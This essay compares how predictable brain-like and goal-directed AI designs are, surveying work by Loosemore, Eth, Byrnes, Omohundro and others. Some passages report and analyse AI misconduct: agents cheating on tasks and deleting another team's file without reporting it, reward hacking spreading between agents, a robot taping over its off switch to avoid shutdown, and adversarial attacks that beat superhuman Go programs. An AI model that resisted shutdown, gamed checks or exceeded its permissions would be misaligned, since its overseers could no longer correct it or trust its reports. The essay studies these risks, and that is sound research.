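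Loosemore's critic doubted that the errors in all those constraints would be independent, and the robot's reliability depends heavily on whether they are. Suppose each of the robot's five judgements is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the robot makes a bad decision when at least three are wrong. If the errors are independent, that happens about 0.9 percent of the time. If all five judgements rely on the same camera image and always go wrong together, it happens 10 percent of the time, the same as with a single judgement. Loosemore answered that the constraints are extremely independent, but he had no measurements to show it.

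He also conceded that nobody can have a mathematical guarantee that a system built on weak constraints will behave correctly. He thought such a system might still be far more reliable than one with guarantees, though people might never be able to prove it. He was therefore giving up formal verification in exchange for one kind of predictability, confidence that things will turn out well. He gave up much of the transparency too, because he defined the logical design by its clear symbols, and the units of his own design have no individual meaning.

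Loosemore argued that the trade was worthwhile because nobody had built a logical AI with human-level general ability, while about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences, namely humans, already existed. This assumes that the human mind is a swarm relaxation system. Even if it is, some humans commit murder, so such a system isn't necessarily safe. Loosemore acknowledged that nobody had yet built a complete AI on this principle. Other researchers couldn't test his own design because he kept most of it private, saying that the mechanisms that made it safe would also make it powerful.

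Large language models have since provided a partial test of Loosemore's argument, because they have no separate utility function to get wrong and are flexible in much the way he expected neural networks to be. OpenAI's agents still hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Loosemore could reply that his design is different, because a language model passes signals forward through its layers and doesn't let its units settle into a stable state.

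### Predicting a machine by its likeness to people

AI safety researchers often warn against anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting a machine to think and feel as people do. In 2017 David Jilk and co-authors argued that this warning doesn't apply to neuromorphic AI, meaning AI that imitates the essential computations of human cognition. They held that reasoning from human psychology is appropriate and even crucial for such a system. They suggested that it may need basic drives towards social interaction to develop its abilities, and that these drives could also give designers a starting point for making it friendly.

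If Jilk and co-authors are right about the drives, safety and ability would partly go together, since a builder who left out the social drives would get a less capable machine. The weak point in their argument is the word "neuromorphic", which they applied to the deep learning methods DeepMind was using at the time. Those networks have little in common with a person beyond layers of simple connected units, so human psychology is a much weaker guide to them than to a machine with human drives and a human childhood.

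In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Daniel Eth applies the argument from likeness to its strongest case, the emulation of a particular person's brain. He thinks an emulation would be much easier to screen for safety than an AI built from scratch, because psychology and psychiatry could help diagnose antisocial tendencies. A psychiatrist doesn't need to know what each neuron is doing to recognise a dangerous patient. Screening could therefore make an emulation more predictable without making it more transparent.

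Eth gives other reasons to prefer emulations. He expects small copying mistakes to be tolerable, since the brain copes with small disturbances. An emulation would also be hard to improve quickly, because the brain is messy, so people would have time to stop a dangerous one. He also points out that none of the billions of existing human-level minds has managed to take over the world.

His optimism doesn't extend to neuromorphic AI, which he agrees with Bostrom is the most dangerous path. He explains this with a curve of expected safety against similarity to the human brain. As a design becomes more like the brain, it gets messier, which makes it harder to align with whatever values its builders choose. But a design that is very similar to the brain already has human values. The messiness starts to reduce safety well before a design is similar enough to have those values, so the curve first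 falls and then rises well above its starting point, in the shape of a J.

Eth drew the curve from this reasoning, without data, but made-up numbers show what it implies. Let x be a design's similarity to the brain, from 0 for an AI built from scratch to 1 for a perfect copy. Suppose ease of alignment contributes 10 − 6x to safety and inherited human values contribute 12x⁴:

safety = 10 − 6x + 12x⁴

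Safety is 10 for an AI built from scratch (x = 0), falls to 7.75 at x = 0.5 and reaches 16 for a perfect copy (x = 1). It returns to 10 at about x = 0.79. If human values appear only in closer copies, so that they contribute 12x⁸, this break-even point moves to about 0.91. A project that aims for a perfect copy but stops at x = 0.8 would therefore produce an AI slightly safer than one built from scratch under the first assumption, and considerably less safe under the second.

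Nobody knows the shape of the curve, and similarity isn't really a single quantity. A design can be human-like in its behaviour, as ACT-R is, or in its neurons, as a spiking network is. The far end of the curve is out of reach for now, since nobody has fully emulated even a fly.

The psychiatric screening has problems of its own. Psychiatrists know how people behave in human bodies, at human speed, among other people. Eth cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that emulations might generally think about 1,000 times faster than humans. At that speed, waiting one minute for somebody to answer a question would feel like almost 17 hours. A test that works on human patients might not work on an emulation living under such different conditions. Eth also notes that each modification to an emulation would risk changing its values, so a clean result would apply only to the version the psychiatrist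 examined.

Who is copied also matters. Eth expects people to favour particularly ethical candidates, at least at first. But in the economy Hanson describes, employers would copy whichever workers made the most money, and Eth grants that this incentive would probably outweigh any preference for good character.

### Copying the steps of human thought

A machine might reason like a person without resembling a brain. In 2023 Conjecture, a London AI company, proposed building such systems and called the approach "cognitive emulation". The systems would do a task in roughly the steps a person would use, and the parts that nobody understands would be as small as possible. People could then follow the reasoning and anticipate its mistakes, which would be like those humans make. Conjecture presented this as a way to build useful AI with known limits, not as a solution for superintelligence.

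The proposal set out an aim, but there was no working system to test it on. By the end of 2024 Conjecture was describing its programme as "cognitive software", with more emphasis on methods for writing AI programs out of steps that a developer can specify and check. This is closer to ordinary software engineering than to imitating a mind. If it makes a system easier to understand, that benefit comes from the explicit steps, which would presumably help just as much if they didn't resemble human thought.

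Amiri Golilarz, Al Khatib and Rahimi (2025), in *Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence*, make a stronger claim for imitating the brain. They propose copying its functions, because they say most brain-inspired AI copies its structure and ends up as a black box. Their framework has separate, explicit modules for perception, attention, memory, learning, reasoning, adaptation and action. For this reason they call it "inherently transparent by design", in contrast to methods that try to explain a black box after it has made a decision.

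Separate modules would help an inspector somewhat. If the hospital robot hit a trolley, she could check whether the perception module had registered the trolley and whether the attention module had passed it on. But many of the modules rely on neural networks, including the reasoning module, where the networks produce quick, associative guesses that symbolic rules then test. She might learn that the attention module had discarded the trolley and still not know why. The adaptation module also changes how the other modules work while the robot is in use, so the robot may have changed since the accident by the time she examines it.

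Amiri Golilarz and colleagues ran two experiments, but neither tested transparency. In one, ordinary image-recognition networks learned to identify 11 kinds of surface, such as brick and grass, from 4,909 samples. They were right 88 percent of the time from photographs, 93 percent from touch-sensor images and 97 percent from both together. This shows that combining senses helps, but the researchers did not measure whether a person could explain or predict the networks' answers. The networks also lacked the framework's memory, reasoning and adaptation modules. The researchers describe the framework as a theoretical blueprint, not a complete system.

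The other experiment bears on Loosemore's claim that networks are insensitive to noise. The researchers calculated a pattern of small changes to an image that would mislead a network, then applied it one randomly chosen pixel at a time. As the altered pixels accumulated, the network's confidence in the correct answer fell and its confidence in a chosen wrong answer rose. They interpret this as an early step towards learning that responds to context, but it looks more like vulnerability. Each altered pixel had little effect alone, but the many small errors added up because they all pushed in the same direction, which is what Loosemore's critic was worried about.

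ACT-R is both brain-like and readable, but its readability seems to come from rules built from meaningful symbols. Loosemore used the same feature to define the logical AI he rejected.

### How a near-copy could go wrong

In their survey, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy list human-like designs and value learning as the two most promising long-term approaches. They note that neural networks can learn to classify some things as people do without being told the pattern, so such networks might pick up moral principles that are too complicated for anyone to write down. Some researchers make a similar point about virtues such as honesty and kindness, which people learn through practice because nobody can define them exhaustively. A machine that learned as people do might acquire them the same way.

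According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the difficulty is that nobody knows how human-like an AI must be to have acceptable values. Even a fairly small difference from humans might give it values that most people would reject. Getting the details right might require extensive knowledge of the brain, and builders who copied the brain without that knowledge might reproduce human intelligence without human values.

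Sotala and Yampolskiy also point out that relatively small injuries can cause major changes in a person's behaviour, whereas Eth expects small copying errors to be tolerable because the brain is resilient. Both can be true because an injury's effect depends on where it is. A builder would need to know which errors are harmless, and can't learn that from the brain's general resilience.

A perfect copy might not be safe either. A few people argue that humanity ought to die out, and an AI that reasoned about ethics just as humans do could reach the same conclusion. Humans also have a long record of abusing power. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite research finding that people who feel powerful place less value on those with less power, see them as objects to manipulate, tend to ignore social norms and feel less compassion for others' suffering. This weakens the case for psychiatric screening, because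 an emulation that behaves well while its examiners can switch it off may behave differently once they can't. It also weakens Eth's point that no human has taken over the world, since many have tried and other people of similar ability often stopped them. Sotala and Yampolskiy think engineers could plausibly design human-like AIs to avoid such problems, but this would mean deliberately departing from the human pattern.

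Their most specific objection concerns LIDA, a cognitive architecture from the computer scientist Stan Franklin. It follows global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised mental processes compete for limited space in conscious attention. In LIDA, small programs called codelets each detect a particular feature of the situation. Codelets form coalitions to bring what they detect to attention, and a coalition that gains enough support determines what the system does. Supporters have suggested adding moral codelets that detect ethically important facts.

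Suppose the hospital robot works this way. A moral codelet detects a frightened patient and contributes a strength of 5, and a codelet that detects obstacles joins it with 3. Their combined strength of 8 exceeds the 7 of the coalition for delivering the parcel on time, so the robot stops. Engineers then improve the robot's sense of time, which raises the punctuality coalition to 9. The robot now pushes past the patient, even though the moral codelet has not changed.

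Good behaviour in such a system depends on the right coalition winning each time. If the robot faces 1,000 of these contests a day and the right coalition wins 99.9 percent of them, it will do the wrong thing about once a day. Sotala and Yampolskiy think it could be very difficult, if not impossible, to ensure that the right coalitions keep winning after drastic changes to the system. Competition would encourage such changes, since a machine that is easy to modify may become more powerful than a faithful copy of a person. After each upgrade, engineers would have to check the contests again, including those in situations the robot has not yet faced.

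## The view that what a system learns matters more than its design family

Bostrom and Loosemore both judged a machine mainly by how its builders designed it. Steven Byrnes, whose theory divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part, thinks the design of a brain-like AI would be fairly easy to understand. In the 2026 revision of his series on the safety of such machines, he says the problem lies in what the machine learns. If he is right, people could understand every line of its source code and still not know what it was trying to do.

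### What programmers write and what the machine learns

Nobody has built the machine Byrnes has in mind. Its steering part would hold rules that people write. Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (2026) compares such rules to "business logic", the code in office software that carries out specific requirements. For example, a tax program might attach an extra form for every company in California or Texas. The brain's equivalents include getting goosebumps when cold, and feeling hungry and finding food more rewarding when underfed.

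Byrnes argues in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2026) that the learning algorithm should be fairly simple too, because it has to work on every subject. It can rely only on very general regularities, for example that patterns tend to recur and that things are often made of other things. The procedure that trains a conventional neural network to recognize images is also short, but pictures of what the network's individual neurons respond to show enormous complexity that no person designed.

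The brain-like machine's world model would start out random or empty and fill up through experience. It might eventually contain facts about tyres, tricks for solving some equations and the rules of thumb a great orator uses to compose a speech. No programmer would have entered any of this, so none of it would be labelled. Byrnes suggests picturing ten million numbered nodes joined by a billion connections. One connection might record that node 1984357 implies node 9238572 with strength 0.16209. This could mean that one brand of tyre often comes with a particular style of hubcap, but an inspector would see only the numbers.

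The missing labels make some goals hard to give the machine. Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) describes a "reward function slot" in the source code, where programmers can put whatever they like. A reward for raising a company's bank balance is easy to write, because a program can look up the balance. A reward for curing Alzheimer's disease or acting ethically depends on concepts that will be somewhere in the world model at best, and may not exist at all early in training. Byrnes thinks the wrong code would produce a machine callously indifferent to people, and that nobody yet knows the right code.

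The same difficulty applies to evolution. Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. The visual cortex might learn to detect such shapes, but the genes can't specify in advance which of its neurons will do so. Byrnes argues that this is why the brainstem has a separate, cruder visual system, which the genes can wire directly to the escape reflex.

Byrnes estimates that more than 90 percent of the brain learns from scratch in this way. Some computational neuroscientists would probably agree, while evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker hold that the cortex has specialised innate modules. Byrnes holds his view partly because the cerebellum contains about 50 billion neurons called granule cells, and he doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify exactly how each one connects. His warning about AI applies to any machine whose builders start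 its world model from random values, whether or not brains start that way.

### Four doubts about reading the learned content

Researchers who study the insides of trained networks hope to supply the missing labels. Byrnes supports their work but doesn't think it would be enough to make brain-like AI safe. He added a passage explaining why after several people told him it would be.

Some learned skills may be hard to describe. A charismatic salesperson relies on thousands of small habits that are hard to put into words, and an inspector who found similar habits in a machine might also struggle to describe them.

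Even if people can work out what any given entry means, there may be millions of entries. At ten minutes each, ten million entries would take about 830 years of full-time work, not counting the time needed to examine the connections between them.

The entries would also keep changing, because a brain-like machine goes on learning while it works. Byrnes guesses that a person edits their world model about five times a second. At that rate, a machine would make 144,000 edits in an eight-hour shift. If each edit took ten minutes to check, checking them all would take 3,000 inspectors working the same shift.

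A firm could pause its machine for every inspection, but Byrnes expects that firm to lose to a less careful competitor running 100,000 machines at full speed.

The objection about competition is more about markets than about how the machines are designed, and a law that made every firm pause would largely answer it. The calculations about inspectors assume that people check everything by hand, but some of what a system learns doesn't need checking, such as what a hospital's robot knows about cars, and software could do much of the reading. Somebody would still have to find the relevant entries among millions of unlabelled ones and have grounds for trusting the software.

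One reader of the series objected that the brain's steering part works without reading thoughts. It can't follow a chess champion's reasoning about a move, but according to Byrnes's theory, it receives forecasts of things it can recognise, such as pain. People could likewise train predictors to turn a robot's plans into forecasts they understand, such as the chance that a patient will fall. This would avoid much of the labelling work. But because the predictors would learn from past examples, they would be least reliable for the robot's newest ideas, the ones inspectors would most want to know about.

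Byrnes doesn't reject interpretability, and he expects it to be useful as one component of a safety plan.

### Whose world model is easier to read?

Some people accept that a brain-like world model would be hard to read but think the alternatives are worse. They expect it to be more compact than a large language model and to use concepts closer to human ones. They also like that it separates knowledge from action, which a language model does not do. A policy network, trained to choose actions, may also encode many things on top of one another.

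With a separate world model, engineers could test a policy they didn't trust by running it in the model instead of the real world. If the simulated hospital robot started pushing patients aside, they could throw away the policy and keep the world model.

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* gives another reason for optimism. It proposes that a world model may store its data in a consistent format, so that researchers who worked out the format could in a sense interpret the whole model at once. They might then be able to see what the AI knows and add or remove concepts. A consistent format is plausible because a planner must be able to use knowledge from any part of the world model, and a shared format would make that easier. It would also be the best answer to the problem of scale, since nobody would have to decode millions of entries separately. But the paper describes its ideas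 about the format as rough. Even with the format known, an engineer who could see that each record consists of two nodes and a strength still wouldn't know which node stands for a patient.

Byrnes calls the comparison a "red herring" because the four problems would need solving even if language models turned out to be harder to read. He told one defender of brain-like world models that he would rather face a 100-kilometre-wide asteroid than a 150-kilometre one, but that either would kill everyone. He also questioned the simulation test. A plan in such a machine might be a list of a few thousand numbered nodes, and he asked how anyone could tell from the list whether the plan would kill 200 million people. The simulation has the same problem, because its results are also numbered nodes until somebody labels them.

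This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks readable world models will make brain-like AI safe. It doesn't settle which design people could understand better, and that may matter a great deal for less powerful machines. If a team needed one year to map one hospital robot's world model and ten years to map another's, the hospital would have a good reason to buy the first robot. Nobody knows yet how large the difference would be, because no brain-like world model of that size exists.

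### The same gap in goal-directed machines

An explicit goal-directed system avoids Byrnes's problem if people write its world model as well as its goal. Deep Blue's programmers supplied the rules of chess, which define checkmate exactly, so they knew what counted as a win in the program. AlphaZero has the same readable goal, but its network learned how to evaluate positions instead of using criteria that people wrote.

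The gap is wider when the goal itself refers to something learned. Suppose the hospital robot's engineers still write a utility of −20 for a damaged parcel, but the robot has learned from examples what counts as damage. Every damaged parcel in the examples had a dented box, so the robot has learned to detect dents. The rough floor of the back corridor breaks the contents of 30 percent of parcels without denting their boxes.

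The robot's world model gives the back corridor no chance of damage and an expected utility of 7.6, as before, against 6.4 for the main corridor. If broken contents count as damage, the true figure for the back corridor is much lower:

0.7 × 7.6 + 0.3 × (−20) = −0.68

The robot takes the back corridor anyway. An engineer who reads the utility function will find the right penalty next to the right word. The mistake is in what that word refers to in the learned world model, so she would have to examine the model, or open some boxes, to find it.

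LeCun's proposed machine has this weakness in both its learned world model and its critic. Inspecting a brain-like learner is therefore much the same task as inspecting a planner of this kind, even though the first design began with neuroscience and the second with decision theory.

### Cheating rates within one design family

If what a system learns matters more than its design family, systems with broadly the same design should be able to behave very differently. Language-model agents provide some evidence of this. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of the tests measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

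Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one case. An agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Gray Swan tested 20 models, including these:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
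| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, although all the agents run on large language models. Models from a single company also differ widely. The measurements are imprecise enough that the order of the best models is uncertain (the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent), but errors of that size can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Someone who knows only that an agent runs on a language model therefore knows very little about how often it will cheat.

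Training is a likely cause. Faisal cites Anthropic research, published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Gray Swan's comparison can't isolate the effect of training, though, because it compares finished products, which may also differ in size and network details. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train copies of one network in different ways and give them all the same test.

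A model's cheating rate also depends on its instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning against cheating, 37.1 percent of the apparent successes involved cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and a warning made four models cheat more often.

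Other agents can have an even larger effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 percent did when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. On a new problem, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

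These results complicate the idea that a model's training fixes its behaviour, but Gray Swan's scores still have a limited use as forecasts. In the tested scenarios, an observer who always predicted that GPT-6.2 Astra would not cheat would be right about 99 percent of the time, while either prediction about Grok 4.7 would be little better than chance. Astra is more predictable in this respect, but its internal workings are no easier to understand. The same prediction might also fail badly if Astra worked in a team where another agent had already cheated.

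The scores also can't show that design family matters less than training, because Gray Swan tested no brain-like learners and no planners with a written utility function. Wide variation within one family doesn't make family a poor predictor, just as species is still a good guide to an animal's weight even though adult dogs range from about 2 to 80 kilograms.

Byrnes thinks the design family matters because it affects what a system learns to want. He argues that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly by imitating people, which arguably helps them follow instructions in a common-sense way. A brain-like machine would rely on reinforcement learning to find solutions that nobody had thought of, and he sees no principled line between a clever solution and a loophole. So on his view, a low cheating rate in a language model, such as Astra's 0.8 percent, is no guide to how a brain-like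 machine would behave.

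## Does knowing a system's goal tell us what it will do?

People who know a machine's goal can sometimes predict the outcome of its work without being able to predict any of the steps. How much they can predict depends on how capable the machine is, how hard it searches, and whether it has the goal they think it has.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, asked in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov plays better chess than some lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart, so he would guess the same next move for either player, the best one he could find himself. But he expects the game to end in one of the many positions where Kasparov has won.

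He compares this to a friend driving a passenger to the airport in a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can predict that the car will end up at the airport without knowing which way it will turn at the next junction. That prediction depends on the friend wanting the passenger to catch the flight, planning well enough and knowing the city.

A commenter replied that a thermostat set to 20°C allows the same kind of forecast. The room will be at 20°C, but nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat's owner lacks information, which a weather forecast could partly supply, whereas Kasparov's opponent can see the whole board but lacks skill, which is harder to acquire.

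Suppose an observer writes down a probability for each chess move Deep Blue might make, and a second program picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Her forecasts of the next move are the same for both programs, yet she should expect Deep Blue to win and the second program to lose. A move she thought unlikely is probably a blunder if the second program makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, its search has probably found something she missed.

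*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof that people can't accurately predict the decisions of a machine smarter than any person. Anyone who could predict them could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the machine, which contradicts the definition. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make statistical forecasts that beat chance. People can also predict what a program will do, without being as smart as it is, by running a copy. A commenter on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asked whether somebody could even work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, and in principle somebody could. But a copy needs the same inputs as the original, and the future inputs to a machine working in a hospital aren't available yet.

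This makes it harder to ensure safety by having a human inspector approve every plan before the machine carries it out. If she approves only plans she would have thought of, the machine can't do much better than she could, but if she approves plans she doesn't understand, she is trusting its goal. She can still check some plans she wouldn't have thought of, because checking a plan is often easier than finding it. A weak chess player can confirm a checkmate in two moves that she would never have spotted, and a hospital inspector can confirm that a route avoids the operating theatres.

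Checking fails when a plan depends on facts the inspector doesn't have. Yampolskiy quotes the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for the extreme case, in which people couldn't recognise a machine's strategy as a winning one even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that uncontainability depends on the setting. A novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. So limits on what a machine can affect may help an inspector more than a precise statement of its goal.

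### Intermediate aims that many goals share

We can predict that the hospital robot will deliver its parcel without knowing what else it will do on the way. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro thinks some of this can be predicted even without knowing the goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

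His example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so it will resist being switched off. More computing power and energy would help it play, so it will try to acquire them, and it has no reason to care whom it hurts. If its goal changed, it would stop pursuing chess, so it will protect the goal. Better software would improve all its future games, so it will try to rewrite itself.

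Omohundro says the argument applies equally to neural networks, theorem provers and other designs. If so, it gives no reason to prefer either brain-like or goal-directed designs, since a brain-like machine that pursued a goal competently would have the same drives as a planner with a written utility function.

He allows exceptions, though. A machine might delete part of its utility function to save storage, or add a preference for revenge to deter attackers. The wording of the goal matters too. If the chess robot's utility is the number in an internal register that counts its wins, it can raise the number without ever playing.

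Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves its designers gave it to search, so more computing power would never lead it to try to stop anyone from unplugging it. This is right about Deep Blue, whose world model contained only a board, but the argument doesn't cover a robot whose world model includes its own off switch.

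Even then, the drive depends on the numbers. Suppose an on-time delivery is worth 10 to the hospital robot and a late one 4, and a nurse may switch the robot off for a while, which would make the parcel late. The robot could tape over the switch first, at a cost of 1. If the chance of being switched off is p:

leave the switch alone: 10 − 6p

tape over it: 9

At p = 0.1 the robot leaves the switch alone, because doing so has an expected utility of 9.4, compared with 9 for taping it. At p = 0.3 it tapes the switch, because the expected utility of leaving it alone falls to 8.2. The choice changes at p = 1/6, which nobody could calculate from the goal alone. Engineers could counteract the drive by assigning a utility of −20 to tampering with the switch, but Omohundro would warn that a capable machine looks for ways around a barrier. The robot might, for example, start avoiding corridors with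 nurses in them.

Mathematicians have tried to make the claim precise. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. In a simple illustration, an agent that is switched off ends in one final state, while an agent that stays on can choose among three others. If the four states have random utilities, staying on is better in 75 percent of cases, because it gives access to three of the four states. With 99 states to choose from, the figure is 99 percent.

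However, developers don't choose goals at random, and wanting to stay switched on is much less extreme than disempowering humanity. Thorstad's criticism of the general argument for power-seeking also applies to theorems of this kind. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic, but concludes that such results are more likely to predict behaviour if agents have chances to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. A delivery robot has no such chance. An engineer can use shared aims to decide which behaviours to test for in such a machine, but can learn little from them about how likely each behaviour is.

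### Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

Forecasts of this kind assume that a machine consistently pursues something. Omohundro expects consistency because inconsistent preferences leave an agent worse off. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ever ending up better off. A rival could charge for each leg of the trip. According to a theorem from economics, an agent can avoid every such trap only by behaving as if it maximised expected utility. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to find and remove its own inconsistencies, then write its goals as an explicit utility function.

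If he is right, the difference between the two families may be temporary, because a brain-like machine that could edit itself would become explicitly goal-directed.

The philosopher Adam Bales sets out the argument's premises and rejects all of them. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, starts with the theorem, which needs four conditions on an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
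- Transitivity: its preferences don't run in circles.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of some third result.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C, provided the risk of C is small enough.

Nobody has shown that an agent that violates continuity can be led into a sure loss. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of C, a 0.01 percent risk, or any smaller risk. It avoids some risk of C each time it pays, though paying may seem foolish.

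Bales also doubts that capable agents will avoid exploitation. Company boards vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences, as when Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Yet companies survive fierce competition. In practice, people who want to take advantage of an agent use fraud, force or better information, and consistent preferences protect against none of these. Consistency also takes computation, and the exact calculation becomes intractable when an agent describes the world in fine detail.

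His last objection, the most important for prediction, is that an observer with enough freedom to choose the utilities can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility, so nothing can be predicted from that description alone. For example, an agent might swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. Its preferences may be circular, or it may prefer a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case it got what it wanted.

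Bales thinks a weaker claim holds, that competition pushes capable systems towards approximate consistency, especially where somebody is likely to exploit them. An observer would still need independent evidence about the system's goals. The theorem also covers only behaviour, so a network that acted exactly as if it had a utility function might not contain one that an engineer could inspect.

### How a strong search magnifies small errors

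Even an agent with a known goal has to estimate how well each plan serves it, and the more plans it considers, the more the errors in those estimates matter. Suppose a planner considers 10 plans that are all truly worth 0, and its estimates are off by random, independent amounts with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the plan that looks best will have an estimated value of about 1.5. With 1,000 plans that figure rises to about 3.2, and with a million to about 4.9. It rises because the planner picks the plan with the largest error in its favour and has more errors to choose from, even though its estimates are as accurate as before.

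Researchers have proposed an alternative called a quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the top tenth of plans. In this example it overrates its choice by about 1.75, and that figure barely changes between 1,000 plans and a million. (Loosemore's networks of weak constraints don't pick the extreme either, since they settle into the first stable state they reach.)

Picking the top plan is still sensible, though, if errors are as well behaved as these. Suppose the plans' true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 1,000 plans scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3 on average, while a random plan from the top tenth is worth about 1.2. Picking the top plan therefore leads to a larger overestimate but a better plan on average.

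The case against maximising rests on extreme errors in the scores. Suppose one plan in the thousand earns an enormous score because of a gap in the goal, like the plan in Byrnes's example to drug people until they express joy. The maximiser picks that plan every time, while the quantilizer picks it once in 100 times on average. That is far safer, but still unacceptable for a robot that plans a hundred deliveries a day.

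### Rewarded for one goal, trained towards another

A learner's goal can differ from the one its trainers rewarded because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. If two goals earn the same reward in every training situation, training does not favour the intended one.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies. A program generates new levels, so an agent can't memorise them. The agents were rewarded only for touching a coin, which in training was always at the far right end of the level. They became good at reaching it.

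The researchers then tested the agents in new levels with the coin in random places. The agents could still jump gaps and dodge enemies, but they mostly ran to the right-hand end, often straight past the coin they were meant to collect. When the researchers moved the coin in just a few percent of the training levels, agents missed it much less often.

An observer who had read the reward function and watched the training would have predicted that the agents would go for the coin. The problem was easy to fix because the researchers already knew which two things had always occurred together. A hospital has many such pairs. If nurses always praised a robot at the ward door, it might have learned to deliver parcels, or to go to doors where there are nurses.

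A planner with a written utility function can't acquire a different one in this way, but the concepts the function refers to can be wrong, as when the robot learned to equate damage with dented boxes.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, should be easy to predict from its goal. Its goal is to win, and the rules define winning exactly. Like AlphaZero, it combines explicit search with a learned evaluation, and it plays far better than any human.

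Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat KataGo. The attacker played against frozen copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions and then stronger ones that searched more. It learned only from its own side of the games. It could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it couldn't inspect the network's weights.

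The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers patched KataGo against this and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. The new attacker won 95.7 percent of games against the patched KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans. Against the unpatched version, it won 72 percent of games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

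The attackers are so bad at Go that amateurs can beat them, yet they beat KataGo, which beats professionals. Yudkowsky's forecast about Kasparov assumed that a strong player is strong against everyone. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents would have justified the same assumption, which would have been wrong. Human experts have also learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

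The attack reveals a fault in KataGo's learned evaluation, not in its goal. The explicit search on top of that evaluation was not enough to correct the fault.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already begun to start a small share of its practice games from hand-made positions that showed the ring attack. The researchers also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other. Both defences worked well against the attacks used in training, but new attackers got through:

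| Defence | Positions KataGo examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The attacker in the first row used a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The other three used variations on the ring that a human player would find no harder to handle than the original. The attacker in the third row needed less than 5 percent of the computing power that went into the defended program.

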